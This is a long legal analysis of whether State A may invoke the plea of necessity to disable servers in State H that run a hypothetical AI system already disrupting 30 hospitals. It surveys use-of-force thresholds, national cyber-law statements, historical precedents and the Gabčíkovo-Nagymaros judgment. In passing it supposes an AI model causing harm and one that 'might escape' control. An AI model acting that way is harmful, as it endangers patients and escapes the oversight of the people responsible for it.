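Suspending processes is the safest option legally. Breaking into the servers to do it does not make the operation a use of force. Buchan finds that states do not treat placing attack software on foreign systems as force, whatever the scale of the intrusion. He adds that placing it there may amount to a threat of force. A can reduce that risk by telling H what the software does and when A will remove it.

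The severity of wiping disks is harder to judge because it depends on what was on them. If A erases only the AI model and the software that runs it, the loss is serious for one customer but does not resemble the effects of an armed attack. The same command would be much more serious if it also erased the records of H's emergency service. A could lower the risk by encrypting the model's files instead of erasing them and giving H the key, since H could then reverse the operation.

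If A wrecks hardware, it causes physical damage to property, which everyone accepts can be force. Software can do this by overwriting the code that a machine needs to start, or by driving components beyond their limits. Some still require a minimum amount of damage. Lahmann imagines Norwegian engineers whose gas pipeline will burst within hours because of malware controlled from a server near Moscow. They can destroy the server with their own malware, and Lahmann examines that operation as an interference with Russian sovereignty that necessity might cover. Destroying one server may fall below the threshold of force, but wrecking four hundred machines comes closer to Stuxnet, which the first Tallinn Manual classed as a use of force.

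The power cut would be a use of force because of the deaths it causes. Those deaths might be indirect, as when someone in H cannot call an ambulance, but New Zealand's test includes consequences that the acting state should reasonably expect. If the harm were grave enough, the operation could also be an armed attack, which would give H a right to defend itself. New Zealand's example of an armed attack is disabling a nuclear reactor's cooling process, with serious damage and loss of life, so a few deaths from failed calls would probably not reach that level.

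A might answer that it never meant to harm anyone in H. According to Buchan, most commentators think that a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it acts intentionally, and the few who have examined the point closely tend to require a hostile intent to use force against the particular state. On that view, a surveillance operation that accidentally wipes critical data abroad is not a use of force. Buchan argues instead that the ban applies regardless of fault. This dispute is unlikely to help A much, because even under the hostile intent test, a state intends forcible effects that are virtually certain to follow from its operation, and A knows that H's emergency calls run through the building.

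The dispute matters more if A uses its own AI system for the operation, as it might with only six hours to act. Buchan warns that such systems can spread to infrastructure in other states and act too fast for their operators to intervene. If he is right about fault, A would be responsible for forcible effects that nobody in its agency intended or foresaw. A tool that can reach only the 400 listed machines would take longer to build but be much easier to justify.

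### Placing A's two options on the scale

A's first option, disabling the 400 servers remotely, lies between suspending processes and wiping disks. On most views it stays below force, provided that the agency does not damage the machines or touch the other 9,600 servers. Someone who believes both that deleting data can be a use of force and that force has no minimum threshold could still disagree. But holding both views would make much ordinary state hacking a breach of the Charter, which is a good reason to doubt the combination.

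The second option, cutting off the whole building for 12 hours, destroys nothing and ends by itself. The 60 million euros that others would lose do not make it a use of force either. Norway is among the states that count economic harm when deciding what is a use of force, but it refers to widespread economic effects and destabilisation, which a loss of this size would not normally cause.

The emergency line is the main problem. If H can reroute the calls within minutes, the operation probably remains a violation of sovereignty, and A can plead necessity if it meets the other conditions. If H cannot reroute them, some people may be unable to call for help for half a day, and A should expect deaths. The option then moves to the fourth row of the table, even though A has cut a network connection rather than the power. A's adviser cannot grade this option without asking H about its backup arrangements.

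### Whether governments accept the plea for cyber operations

Schaller wrote in 2017 that he knew of no state practice on necessity in cyber incidents. The eight national statements in CCDCOE's collection all came later, the earliest in 2019. Three of them describe the kind of operation A has in mind. Germany accepts "active counter-operations" in some situations where a state could rely on neither countermeasures nor self-defence. The Netherlands says that necessity may justify using offensive cyber capabilities against another state. Norway gives an example of action in a third country in which the victim may destroy the hostile operation as well as disrupt it.

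Other governments are briefer or more cautious about necessity. Japan devotes one sentence to the plea and accepts it where a state satisfies Article 25. Switzerland says the exceptions in the law of state responsibility may also apply to cyber operations. Sweden agrees that necessity applies, but only in rare cases. France describes the decision to respond as discretionary and political.

The Czech Republic joined this group in 2024 with one of the firmer endorsements. It accepts that the damage need not be physical, and that a state may act before it has assessed the total damage. The African Union (2024) was more guarded. It left open whether countermeasures are lawful at all, but on necessity it reserved its position only on "the restrictions on invoking necessity", so it seems to assume that the plea exists.

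Statements from 2025 add little direct support for the plea. New Zealand discusses retorsion, countermeasures, self-defence and recourse to the UN, but does not mention necessity. Its narrow view of sovereignty reduces the need for the plea, because fewer remote operations would be unlawful in the first place. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* summarises New Zealand's statement together with those of Thailand and South Korea. Thailand considers that an operation below the level of force is still internationally wrongful, and CADE describes South Korea's view of sovereignty as close to Thailand's. States with such a broad view have more need of a defence, but CADE's summary contains no position on the plea from either country. It does mention the "necessity of countermeasures" in South Korea's paper, but the phrase refers to victims' need to be able to take countermeasures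 and does not cover action against a blameless state.

The United States, Britain, China and Russia are missing from CCDCOE's collection, though they may have addressed the plea elsewhere. The documented support comes from seven European states and Japan. These eight are about a quarter of the 32 countries that, according to Digital Watch's report on a UN session, have published positions on international law in cyberspace.

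The missing powers have given some indications of what they think. Britain objected to the draft article on necessity in 1998 because it "would be open to very serious abuse", according to a UN document that Lahmann cites. Britain also needs the plea less than most states do because of its position on sovereignty. The American view that remote operations are not automatically unlawful reduces the United States' need for the plea too, but by less. China and Russia told the UN session that they wanted new legal instruments to fill gaps in the existing framework, whereas Britain, Japan and South Korea considered existing law sufficient. The Chinese and Russian position suggests some doubt about applying old rules to new technology, but Digital Watch does not report any objection to necessity in particular.

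### Whether Rule 26 reflects customary law

A has to show that the general plea of necessity is customary law and that nothing about computers excludes it. This is because Rule 26 applies a general rule to computers, and New Zealand describes a consensus among states that international law applies to what they do in cyberspace. If A needed a special customary rule for cyber operations, the evidence would fall far short, since there are only eight statements and no known case of a government invoking the plea.

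Schaller accepted in 2017 that the plea itself had a sound basis in custom and that the three conditions in the text of Rule 26 reflected it adequately. He was less sure about the condition that the act must not seriously impair another state's essential interests, which Rule 26 leaves to its commentary. He found little state practice to support that condition. In 1990, the arbitrators in the *Rainbow Warrior* dispute between New Zealand and France called the draft article controversial. Later tribunals dealing with Argentina's financial crisis generally assumed that Article 25 was customary without showing why.

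The national statements weaken this doubt. The Netherlands, France and the Czech Republic each include a version of the condition, Japan adopts it by referring to Article 25, and Germany says that the Commission's articles reflect customary law on necessity. Because these governments were accepting a limit on their own freedom to act, their statements carry some weight as evidence of what they believe the law requires. The African Union's reservation supports the doubt because it concerns the restrictions themselves, and the African Union has far more members than these five states.

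There is still no evidence of how states act in practice, and a government that endorses the plea in a position paper may object strongly when another state uses it against servers on its territory. None of the eight statements mentions an AI system that acts without orders. A's adviser should therefore base the plea on Article 25 as general customary law, and cite Rule 26 and the national statements to show that several governments expect that law to apply to computers.

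## What past destruction and seizure of foreign property shows, and why the rule was drawn narrowly

If A pleads Article 25 as customary law, H's lawyers will ask what states have done. The record is old and thin, and consists mostly of incidents in which governments took or destroyed foreigners' ships and supplies. Some of those governments never claimed to be acting out of necessity. The Commission described the plea in these cases as "accepted in principle, or at least not rejected". Sloane (2012), in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, considers this weak support for a customary rule.

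### Ships, supplies and a stranded tanker

In 1795, during its war with France, Britain captured the *Neptune*, an American ship carrying food to Bordeaux. It kept the cargo and paid the owners the invoice price plus a profit of 10%. The owners wanted the higher price they would have received in Bordeaux, and took their claim to a British-American arbitration commission. One of Britain's defences was that it had faced a food shortage. In 1797 the commissioners rejected this defence and awarded the owners the difference. They did not rule out a plea of extreme necessity, but said a government must first exhaust its other means of preserving itself. H could cite the case against A, because Britain lost even though it had paid the blameless owners.

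In the Anglo-Portuguese dispute of 1832, the Portuguese government took treaty-protected property from British residents to feed its troops while fighting an insurgency. The British consul general reported that Portugal claimed a right to the property "under the plea of necessity". Herbert Jenner, the Crown's legal adviser, replied that the treaty did not stop Portugal from using means "absolutely and indispensably necessary" to its safety. His reply is unusually good evidence for the plea because he was a lawyer for the injured state, but it was internal advice, which is weaker evidence than a public statement by his government. Schaller's account of the dispute mentions no payment to the owners.

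Jenner had given similar advice in 1829 about the *Chichester*, a British ship that Mexico detained under an embargo. Mexico expected a Spanish attack and wanted to keep information from reaching the Spanish squadron. The Commission did not include this incident in its commentary, but it could help A, because Mexico held the ship temporarily and did not destroy it. However, Mexico and Portugal both acted in their own territory, and A would be acting inside another country.

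In 1837, Americans who sympathised with a rebellion in Canada were using the steamer *Caroline* to help the rebels. A British force crossed into New York, boarded the ship, set it on fire and let it drift towards Niagara Falls. The attack killed at least one American. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, demanded that Britain show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Lord Ashburton, Britain's envoy, replied that a strong necessity could suspend respect for another state's territory, but only for the shortest possible period and within the narrowest limits. The two governments accepted the same principle but never agreed on whether Britain had met it. Britain expressed regret, and the settlement included no payment.

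The Russian fur seals dispute began because hunting at sea had reduced the number of seals near Russia's coast. In 1892 a Russian cruiser seized three British sealing ships more than forty miles from the Commander Islands, far outside Russian waters, although no treaty barred British hunters from the area. The next year Russia banned sealing within ten nautical miles of its coast and within thirty nautical miles of the islands. Its foreign minister wrote of the "absolute necessity" of immediate measures, but also suggested treating the seizures as force majeure and comparing them to self-defence. Britain accepted Russia's claims only for the future, and Sloane concludes that this arrangement ruled out reparations.

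In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran onto rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. After several attempts to contain the oil failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil remaining on board. The government gave no legal justification, but stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. According to Schaller, neither the owner nor any government protested. Britain paid the owner nothing, and in 1969 the owner paid 3 million pounds to settle British and French pollution claims.

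### How much each incident helps A

| Incident | Armed force | Blameless owner | Necessity as a legal argument | Value to A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Neptune*, 1795 | Yes, to capture a neutral ship | Yes | Yes, but it failed | Mainly a warning to exhaust other means |
| Portugal, 1832 | No cross-border operation | Yes | Yes | Moderate: the injured state's lawyer accepted the plea |
| *Caroline*, 1837 | Yes, on foreign territory | No, the ship was helping rebels | Yes, mixed with self-defence | Strong on the principle, poor as a model for the operation |
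| Fur seals, 1892–93 | A warship seized three vessels | They broke no treaty, but hunting caused the decline | Doubtful | Slight |
| *Torrey Canyon*, 1967 | Yes, against a wreck at sea | No, the ship had run aground | No | Moderate: similar facts and no protest |

The *Torrey Canyon* incident most closely resembles the case of a server running a dangerous AI system. The danger came from a private ship that nobody had sent to attack Britain, and Liberia, whose flag it flew, was not to blame. Britain tried gentler methods before it bombed the wreck. But the ship lay on the high seas, and no other business depended on it. A, by contrast, would be entering H's territory and interfering with a building that serves H's emergency line. The *Caroline* incident did involve foreign territory, but A should not model its operation on it, because the Charter now bans the kind of force that Britain used.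 An adviser can cite the two incidents for different points, but the brief should not suggest that either covers the whole case.

Sloane objects that the Commission counted incidents as precedents for the plea even though the governments involved had not pleaded necessity. He finds no evidence that either side in the fur seals dispute thought it was arguing about necessity as a legal defence, and he thinks the Commission relied on the Russian minister's choice of words. He makes the same criticism of its use of a later fishing dispute, in which Canada called its seizure of a Spanish trawler "necessary" but did not think it had broken any rule that required a defence.

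Sloane is probably right about the seals. The *Torrey Canyon* is harder to dismiss, because what the British government said about extreme danger and failed alternatives matches two conditions of Article 25, whatever label it used. Still, other governments' silence is weak evidence of what they believed the law to be, since they may simply have been glad that Britain burned the oil. Sloane also points out that states soon concluded a treaty on oil spills, which he thinks could just as easily suggest that they wanted clear rules instead of unilateral judgment.

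### Debts and the survival of the state

Sloane's second objection matters more for A. He argues that the old authorities recognised necessity only when the state's existence or security was in danger, whereas Article 25 protects any "essential interest". The disruption of 30 hospitals is a disaster, but it does not threaten A's existence as a state, and even the loss of the electricity grid might not. If the older rule is the only one that is customary law, A could lose even if it proves all its facts.

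The Ottoman Empire had promised to compensate Russia for losses in the war of 1877–78, but it paid late and then refused to pay interest. In the *Russian Indemnity* case of 1912, the arbitrators accepted that the empire had faced financial difficulties "of the utmost seriousness", made worse by insurrections and wars. But they held that paying about six million francs would not have endangered its existence. Sloane thinks Article 25 would probably have protected the empire, because its finances could count as an essential interest and going without the interest payments did not seriously harm Russia.

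A can get more help from *Société Commerciale de Belgique*, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1939. Greece had run out of money to pay a Belgian company for building railways. Belgium's lawyer agreed in principle that a state need not pay a debt if doing so would jeopardise its essential public services. Sloane accepts that this statement supports the wider test, but only weakly. It was one statement in a long litigation, Greece claimed that its existence was at stake, and the Court did not decide whether Greece was able to pay. A's adviser can cite the statement as a concession by a government's lawyer, but not as a ruling.

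Sloane found no international tribunal that had upheld a plea of necessity before this century. He thinks later authorities overstated the plea's standing by citing one another. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice relied on the International Law Commission's draft without examining state practice. The Commission then cited the Court in support of its final text, and in 2004 the Court treated that text as custom. Sloane concludes from this that Article 25 probably went beyond existing law when the Commission adopted it in 2001.

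His conclusion does not defeat A's plea, because customary law can change and the national statements on cyber operations came after his article. Lahmann takes them as a sign that states now generally accept the plea, though he acknowledges that scholars still have reservations. A would therefore do better to argue that the broader rule has become custom since 2001 than to claim that the *Caroline* and seal-hunting incidents had already established it.

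### Self-preservation, Copenhagen and Belgium

The older rule came from early writers' assumption that international law existed for independent states, and that no state could be expected to obey it if obeying would destroy it. Hugo Grotius, writing in 1625, thought that necessity gave a right to intercept goods on their way to an enemy, on condition of restitution. Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that a nation without food could compel its neighbours to sell their surplus at a fair price, and could take it by force if they refused. It could also demand foreigners' ships, wagons, horses and labour, but ought to pay if it had the means.

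This doctrine set strict conditions, but did little to limit what a state could do once it met them. Sloane writes that a threatened state's right to survive took precedence over any injury to the other state, and he finds no weighing of interests in these writers. That may be slightly too strong, since Vattel lets a starving nation compel only neighbours who have more food than they need to supply it. But nobody had to ask whether the neighbour would suffer more than the threatened state. Each government also judged its own danger, since no court had to hear the claim.

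In a notorious case from 1807, Britain feared that Napoleon would take over the fleet of neutral Denmark. It demanded the ships, bombarded Copenhagen when the Danes refused, and carried the fleet away. In a later arbitration over seals in the Bering Sea, a lawyer for the United States cited this seizure and the *Caroline* as examples of lawful necessity. Yamada's *State of Necessity in International Law* reproduces the exchange that followed. The president of the tribunal asked whether such cases lay outside "this sphere of law and right". When the lawyer insisted that they lay within it, the president replied that he did "not think the whole world generally considers it so".

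In August 1914 Germany invaded Luxembourg and Belgium, whose neutrality it had promised to respect. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the German parliament that the invasion broke international law, but argued that France was ready to march through Belgium, that Germany could not wait, and that necessity knows no law. He also promised to make good the wrong once Germany had achieved its military aims. Admitting the breach and offering compensation was much what Grotius and Vattel had advised, but Germany did so while its army was occupying countries that had not attacked it. After that, anyone who wanted to keep the plea of necessity had to find a limit on it besides a promise of compensation.

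### From Ago's draft to Article 25

Roberto Ago, the Italian lawyer then in charge of the Commission's work on state responsibility, proposed the modern version of the plea in 1980. He tried to separate it from the old doctrine, writing that self-preservation and necessity were "in no way identical". Sloane replies that the precedents link them closely, and his account is more convincing as history. But Ago had good reason to separate them, because if the plea rests on a state's right to survive, it is hard to explain why the state should ever hold back out of concern for others.

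The Commission's draft Article 33 contained most of the conditions now in Article 25, but some members wanted more protection for the innocent state. The International Law Commission's *1618th Meeting* (1980) records a proposal for a fourth paragraph, under which a successful plea would not remove the obligation to repair the damage. The Commission later left compensation open in a separate article. In the same debate, another member warned that readers could take the draft to mean that necessity made the act lawful towards every state in the world. This would matter to State T, whose residents use the payment processor in H's data centre. The final text refers to the "State or States" to which the acting state owes the obligation, so A cannot consider only H.

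Later in 1980, a delegate in a United Nations debate argued that courts had to be able to settle these disputes, because a state that claims necessity must not be the only judge of whether the necessity exists. The Commission agreed with the principle, but the Articles gave no court new power to hear a case, so H could still have no court to hear its case.

Governments and tribunals remained uneasy about the draft. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in a New Zealand harbour. France later agreed to keep two of the agents on a Pacific island but removed them too early. In their 1990 ruling on that removal, the arbitrators compared necessity with distress and remarked on the "controversial character" of draft Article 33. Other governments shared the worry Britain raised in 1998. Mongolia, for example, warned that balancing a state's own interests against its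 international obligations was difficult and open to abuse.

Crawford (1999) reviewed the draft in *Second report on State responsibility* while these objections were still unresolved. According to Sloane, Crawford suggested that the usual balance between two states' interests should not apply in the same way to obligations owed to all states. The text that the Commission adopted two years later kept the plea but extended protection to the interests of every state to which the acting state owes the obligation, and of the international community as a whole. The draft had excluded the plea where a treaty ruled it out, and the final text excluded it where any international obligation did so. The bar on breaching peremptory norms moved to Article 26.

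The 1980 draft protected only an essential interest "of the State", but the Commission dropped those words in 2001, which made the plea broader in one respect. Sloane fears that "essential interest" will prove too elastic even without this change. His concern is reasonable, because a government can describe many things as essential, whereas few can plausibly claim that their state is about to disappear.

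The final text would nevertheless have barred Germany's plea of necessity in 1914. Even if France had posed a real danger, occupying Belgium seriously impaired Belgium's essential interests, and this alone defeats the plea. The obligation itself arguably excluded necessity too, because a promise of neutrality is meant for wartime. Germany had declared war on Russia and France before its troops entered Belgium, which suggests that it had contributed substantially to its own emergency. Article 26 would separately bar the plea because the invasion was an act of aggression.

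The case against Britain's seizure of the Danish fleet depends more on the words "grave and imminent peril" and "only way". Britain acted on a prediction about what Napoleon would do with ships he did not have. If it could have protected itself by patrolling the sea or reaching an agreement with Denmark, seizure was not the only way. Even if the prediction was sound and nothing else would have worked, Britain was still taking Denmark's means of defence, and bombarding a city to get them. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes the modern plea as a defence for breaching an obligation to a "less imperilled State", which hardly describes Denmark under bombardment.

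The drafters did not necessarily write each phrase in response to one of these episodes. Sloane thinks some of the conditions resemble rules of national criminal law, though the drafting records contain little evidence that the Commission deliberately copied those rules. The wording still excludes the worst claims governments had made under the old doctrine, including claims by governments that were frightened and sincere.

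### Abuse of the plea in remote operations

Schaller expects that governments will again be tempted to use the plea of necessity as a pretext, this time for cyber operations, because incidents develop quickly and their sources are hard to identify. He adds that doubts about whether customary international law protects other states' essential interests make it easier for a government to act without considering how its operation will affect them.

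Lahmann reads the strict conditions of Article 25 as a guard against such pretexts, but somebody has to check whether a state has met them. A false claim of necessity is harder to expose in a remote operation than in an invasion. Belgium could see the German army in 1914, but H may not know who entered the 400 servers or what was on them, and A may have erased the evidence.

A small remote operation usually does much less harm than an invasion, which favours A. Disabling 400 servers and causing a loss of 3 million euros is not comparable to occupying a country. But such an operation is also easier to repeat, and governments may be tempted to plead necessity in disputes over which they would never have sent ships or troops. The host state's losses from any single operation might be too small to justify a lawsuit.

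Schaller does not suggest abolishing the plea. The procedures he wants could begin as a voluntary code of conduct. He thinks governments have an interest in agreeing on them because each may one day need the plea, and may also be harmed when another state invokes it. Abolition might achieve little. Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon* without making a legal argument, and governments that prefer to act secretly do not need a public defence. A government that pleads necessity at least has to admit what it did and give evidence that others can challenge.

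However, reciprocity may not be enough to restrain powerful states. Lahmann reports the objection that an exceptional defence like necessity favours them at the expense of the rule of law, but he expects it to be particularly useful to smaller states, which often cannot trace an attack quickly enough to rely on countermeasures. Both claims may be true, because the plea removes a legal obstacle for a small state, but the state still needs people who can find and disable the right machines. A large state is more likely to have them, and has less to fear if the host state retaliates.

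A government could adapt the argument for seizing the Danish fleet to AI, claiming that a rival's most capable model might escape or fall into hostile hands, and disable the data centre before anything happened. Some such fears might be reasonable. But if a model's power alone were enough to justify this, every country with an advanced AI industry could become a target, and its rivals would often have commercial and military reasons to attack it. Article 25 requires evidence of a particular peril, not just of a capability that could be dangerous in some circumstances.

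A has better evidence than Britain had in 1807, because the system is already disrupting 30 hospitals. But A could still weaken its position by taking something for itself, as Britain did when it sailed away with the Danish ships. If A's agency copies the model or other customers' data for its own use, H will have good reason to call the emergency a pretext. A does need to preserve evidence, which is another reason to encrypt the model's files instead of erasing them. It should also keep its own records of what the system was doing and what its agency changed.

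## How the International Court of Justice applied the test in Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros

The Commission drafted the modern conditions in 1980, so the older incidents cannot show how a court would apply them. The fullest judicial application is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), in which Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning its part of a dam project on the Danube. Hungary lost by fourteen votes to one. The Court explained its reasons at some length, and the lawyers for both A and H would start with that judgment.

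### Two dams on the Danube

In September 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a joint system of dams, locks and power stations on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. A 720-megawatt power station would stand at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia, and a 158-megawatt one at Nagymaros in Hungary. The two countries would share the costs and the electricity equally. A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would create a reservoir and divert most of the river into a canal to Gabčíkovo. According to Hungary, the Gabčíkovo plant would release water only twice a day, when demand for electricity peaked, and the Nagymaros dam would even out the surges downstream.

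By the spring of 1989 the Dunakiliti dam was 90% complete and the Gabčíkovo dam 85%, but work on the Nagymaros dam had hardly begun. Opposition to the project was growing in Hungary, mainly on environmental grounds. In May the Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros and commissioned studies. In July it suspended work at Dunakiliti, and in October it abandoned Nagymaros. After negotiations failed, Czechoslovakia built a substitute dam on its own territory, and in October 1992 it diverted most of the Danube into a canal.

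Hungary claimed a "state of ecological necessity". It feared that the Nagymaros dam would erode the riverbed and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. It also expected groundwater to fall around Gabčíkovo and floodplain wildlife to die out, because the old riverbed might receive as little as 50 cubic metres of water a second. Slovakia, which inherited Czechoslovakia's side of the dispute in 1993, replied that Hungary was exaggerating and that the two countries could have remedied most of the problems.

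The Court could hear the case only because both governments agreed to it. Hungary applied alone in 1992, admitting that the Court had no jurisdiction, and Czechoslovakia took no action on the application. If A and H have not accepted a court's jurisdiction in advance, H will also need A's agreement before the court can hear its case.

### Conditions that a state must meet together

Hungary and Slovakia agreed that draft Article 33 set the test. The Court held that customary law recognises the plea, but only in exceptional cases. It added that the state concerned "is not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions.

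The Court also held that the conditions are cumulative, so H needs to win on only one of them to defeat the plea. A cannot use the scale of the danger to make up for having ignored a lawful alternative. Suppose an adviser gives A an 80% chance on each of the six conditions in Article 25. If the conditions were independent, A's chance of winning would be about 26%. They are not really independent, because the same evidence bears on several of them, but a government that feels fairly confident about every condition may still be likely to lose.

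The Court had "no difficulty" in accepting that Hungary's concern for the natural environment related to an essential interest, so Hungary met that condition. It cited the Commission's view that an essential interest need not involve the state's existence. That view helps A answer Sloane's objection about the older authorities, because A would not have to claim that losing its hospitals and electricity grid would destroy the state.

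### Why the danger was too uncertain

The Court accepted that a peril is a risk rather than actual damage. But it required the state to have established the peril at the time it acted, and "the mere apprehension" of a possible peril was not enough. Hungary had repeatedly described its own position in 1989 as one of uncertainty and had asked for more research.

The Court associated imminence with "immediacy" or "proximity", but allowed for dangers that develop slowly. A distant peril can count as imminent if the state establishes, when it acts, that the harm is certain and inevitable. So a government might rely on necessity against pollution that will reach its drinking water in twenty years, if it can already show that nothing will stop the pollution. Hungary had difficulty meeting this test because most of the dangers it alleged were both distant and uncertain.

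At Nagymaros, the harm from the upstream reservoir depended on how much the power plants would run in bursts at peak hours, and the two countries had not yet settled the final operating rules. The threat to Budapest's wells looked more urgent. However, digging for building materials had already lowered the riverbed near the wells to the depth required by the treaty before 1980. Much of the danger had therefore already materialised, and the project was not its only cause.

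Around Gabčíkovo, Hungary feared slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. A committee of its own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after construction. The Court found that the report did not express any awareness of an established peril.

Both governments submitted large amounts of scientific evidence, but the Court did not decide whose was better. It relied heavily on what Hungary and its experts had said in 1989. A should expect its own statements to be used in the same way. If its analysts write that they cannot tell whether the AI system will reach the grid, H's lawyers will quote them. Hiding such doubts would be worse, since A has to show what it knew when it acted. Its records should explain why the evidence pointed to a real danger despite the doubts.

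This standard is hard to meet when experts do not yet understand the danger, and an AI system's behaviour may be as difficult to forecast as the ecology of a floodplain. A has a stronger case than Hungary did because 30 hospitals are already in trouble. Still, the Court's treatment of the riverbed suggests that A must distinguish the damage already done from the harm that disabling the servers could prevent.

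### Hungary's alternatives and its own conduct

The Court thought Hungary could have protected Budapest's water without abandoning the works. It could have regularly discharged gravel into the river below the dam to replace what the current carried away, or treated river water for drinking. Treatment would have cost more, but the Court said the extra cost did not decide the matter. Near Gabčíkovo, Hungary could have used the Dunakiliti dam to control part of the flow. The treaty also allowed it to take extra water if it accepted a smaller share of the electricity.

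The Court also noted that negotiations might have produced a revised project and later deadlines. H could make a similar argument about its pending court order. But if A's 6-hour forecast is sound, A can distinguish its case from Hungary's, because H's order would come too late to protect A's grid, whereas Hungary had years before most of the harm could occur.

Hungary would have lost even if it had proved a state of necessity, because the Court found that Hungary had "helped, by act or omission to bring it about". Hungary had accepted the treaty after extensive studies and presumably knew the situation as experts then understood it. In 1983 it asked to slow the work, mainly for economic reasons. In February 1989 it agreed with Czechoslovakia to speed the work up, but suspended it three months later.

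The Court's reasoning about Hungary's contribution is less convincing than the rest. Hungary's changes of policy made it look unreliable, but they did not obviously cause the ecological danger. Its agreement to build the dams is better evidence of a contribution, because the danger would have come from the dams. The Court had already rejected the plea on other grounds, so it did not need to explain in detail how much contribution bars the plea. H could still use the passage against A if A's regulators had approved the AI system after reading warnings about it.

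The Court did not consider whether Hungary had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia, because the plea had already failed. The judgment therefore gives A no guidance on how a court would treat the risk to H's emergency line.

### Compensation and duties after the emergency

Hungary conceded that it would have to compensate its partner even if its plea succeeded. The Court recorded this concession but did not rule on whether the law would require compensation in that case. Since the plea failed, Hungary owed compensation under the ordinary rule that a state pays for the damage its wrongful act causes. Slovakia owed compensation too, because Czechoslovakia had unlawfully diverted the river. The Court suggested that the two governments settle by cancelling their claims against each other. H can cite Hungary's concession, though not as a ruling, when it asks A for 3 million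 euros.

Hungary had also cited necessity as a reason for ending the treaty altogether in May 1992. The Court rejected this argument because a treaty may lie dormant during a state of necessity, but the duty to comply with it revives as soon as the necessity ends. Similarly, A would have to respect H's sovereignty again once the danger from the AI system had passed, and could not keep its access to the servers for possible later use.

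The Court did not, however, order Hungary to build the Nagymaros dam. By 1997 both countries had in effect given up running the plants at peak hours, so the dam no longer had a purpose. The Court told them to negotiate over how to achieve the treaty's aims with the existing structures.

### Guinea's customs laws and Israel's wall

Two years later, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) considered the plea in *The M/V "Saiga" (No. 2) Case* (1999). The *Saiga* was a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. *ITLOS Flags its Intent* (2001) recounts that it was refuelling fishing boats in Guinea's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which a coastal state has special rights over resources. Guinean patrol boats arrested the *Saiga* by force for breaking customs law.

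Guinea argued that it needed to protect its customs revenue. The tribunal found no evidence of a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest. It added that, however essential the revenue was, applying customs law so far out at sea could not be the only way to protect it. Guinea's plea was much weaker than A's would be, since it concerned lost taxes. But A would still have to show why it had to break the law to protect its interest, as well as how important that interest was.

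In 2004 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. Israel defended the wall as protection against attacks. In paragraph 140 the Court repeated that the conditions for necessity are strict and cumulative. It rejected the plea because it was not convinced that building the wall along the chosen route was the only means of protecting Israel's interests.

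The reference to the route is useful for the worked case because it shows that a government may have a real security problem and its plea may still fail over where or how widely it acts. Even if A had to stop the AI system, it would have to explain why it cut off the whole building when it could have disabled only 400 servers. But the Court dealt with the plea in a single paragraph and did not set out what else Israel could have done.

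The 2004 opinion is the latest ruling by either court in Schaller's survey. The later decisions he discusses are arbitral awards on Argentina's financial crisis. His survey ends in 2017, so A's adviser should check for newer judgments.

None of the three rulings concerned an emergency measured in hours or a remote operation against computers. Hungary stopped work it had promised to do, while A would be interfering with machines in another country. A court might allow A more room for error because A had so little time, but these rulings do not establish that it would.

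### The missing state practice

Schaller shares Sloane's objection that the 1997 judgment treated the plea as customary law without citing any state practice.

One reason may be that neither side disputed the draft conditions. Slovakia argued that a state could not use necessity to escape a treaty, but accepted draft Article 33 as the test for the plea itself. Hungary's lawyers included Crawford, who later revised the draft, and Slovakia's included Václav Mikulka, a member of the Commission. An agreement between two governments on the test for their own dispute is weak evidence that all other states accept it.

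ITLOS then relied on the 1997 judgment when it applied the conditions to Guinea. Schaller doubts that the International Court of Justice meant to endorse all of them as custom. His doubt is hard to reconcile with the judgment, in which the Court listed five conditions, including protection of the other state's essential interests, and then wrote, "Those conditions reflect customary international law." It is more plausible for the 2004 opinion, where the Court referred more cautiously to a text by the Commission and quoted only part of it.

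Sloane also repeats the legal scholar David Caron's warning that judges might apply the Articles word for word because they look like a treaty. The UN General Assembly had only commended the Articles to governments' attention and left their future status open.

Neither A nor H would gain much from making this criticism in court, because A needs the broad term "essential interest" and H needs the condition that protects its own essential interests. Both come from the Commission's text, and the Court cited no state practice to support either. Even if scholars are right that the test's foundations are weak, a court would probably apply the whole test again, as judges did in 1997 and 1999.

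### Questions a court would put to A

If A disabled the servers and H brought a case that a court could hear, the judges would probably ask:

1. Which obligation to H did the operation breach, and does that obligation allow a plea of necessity?
2. Which interest was A protecting, and why was it essential?
3. What did A know about the danger when it gave the order, and which records from that time show this?
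4. What was the 6-hour forecast based on, and how certain was it?
5. What further harm could the operation prevent, given that the system had already disrupted 30 hospitals and copies might be running elsewhere?
6. Which lawful measures did A try or consider, and why would they have failed or come too late?
7. Why did A choose this method, and could it have affected fewer machines or done less damage?
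8. What did A know about H's emergency calls, State T's payments and the building's other users?
9. Did A's own decisions about the company that built the system help to cause the emergency?
10. When did the danger end, and how soon afterwards did A give up its access to the servers?
11. What has A offered to pay those who suffered losses?

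## Showing a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest

State A must show that the AI system poses a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest. Hungary lost in 1997 partly because it could not show that the danger was certain enough when it stopped work. The adviser should define the interest first, because the more basic it is, the less serious the harm may need to be.

### Naming the interest

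Arimatsu and Schmitt list interests that are essential to every state, including economic well-being, national security, and the availability of healthcare, power, food and clean water. A's hospitals and electricity grid provide two of these, so H is unlikely to dispute that an essential interest is at stake. Other cases are harder because the same facility can be essential in one country and not in another. Keeping the main ports open is probably an essential interest for a country that imports most of its food, medicine or fuel by sea. If those goods arrive by road, the ports may not qualify, although a vaccine shipment passing through one during a pandemic still could.

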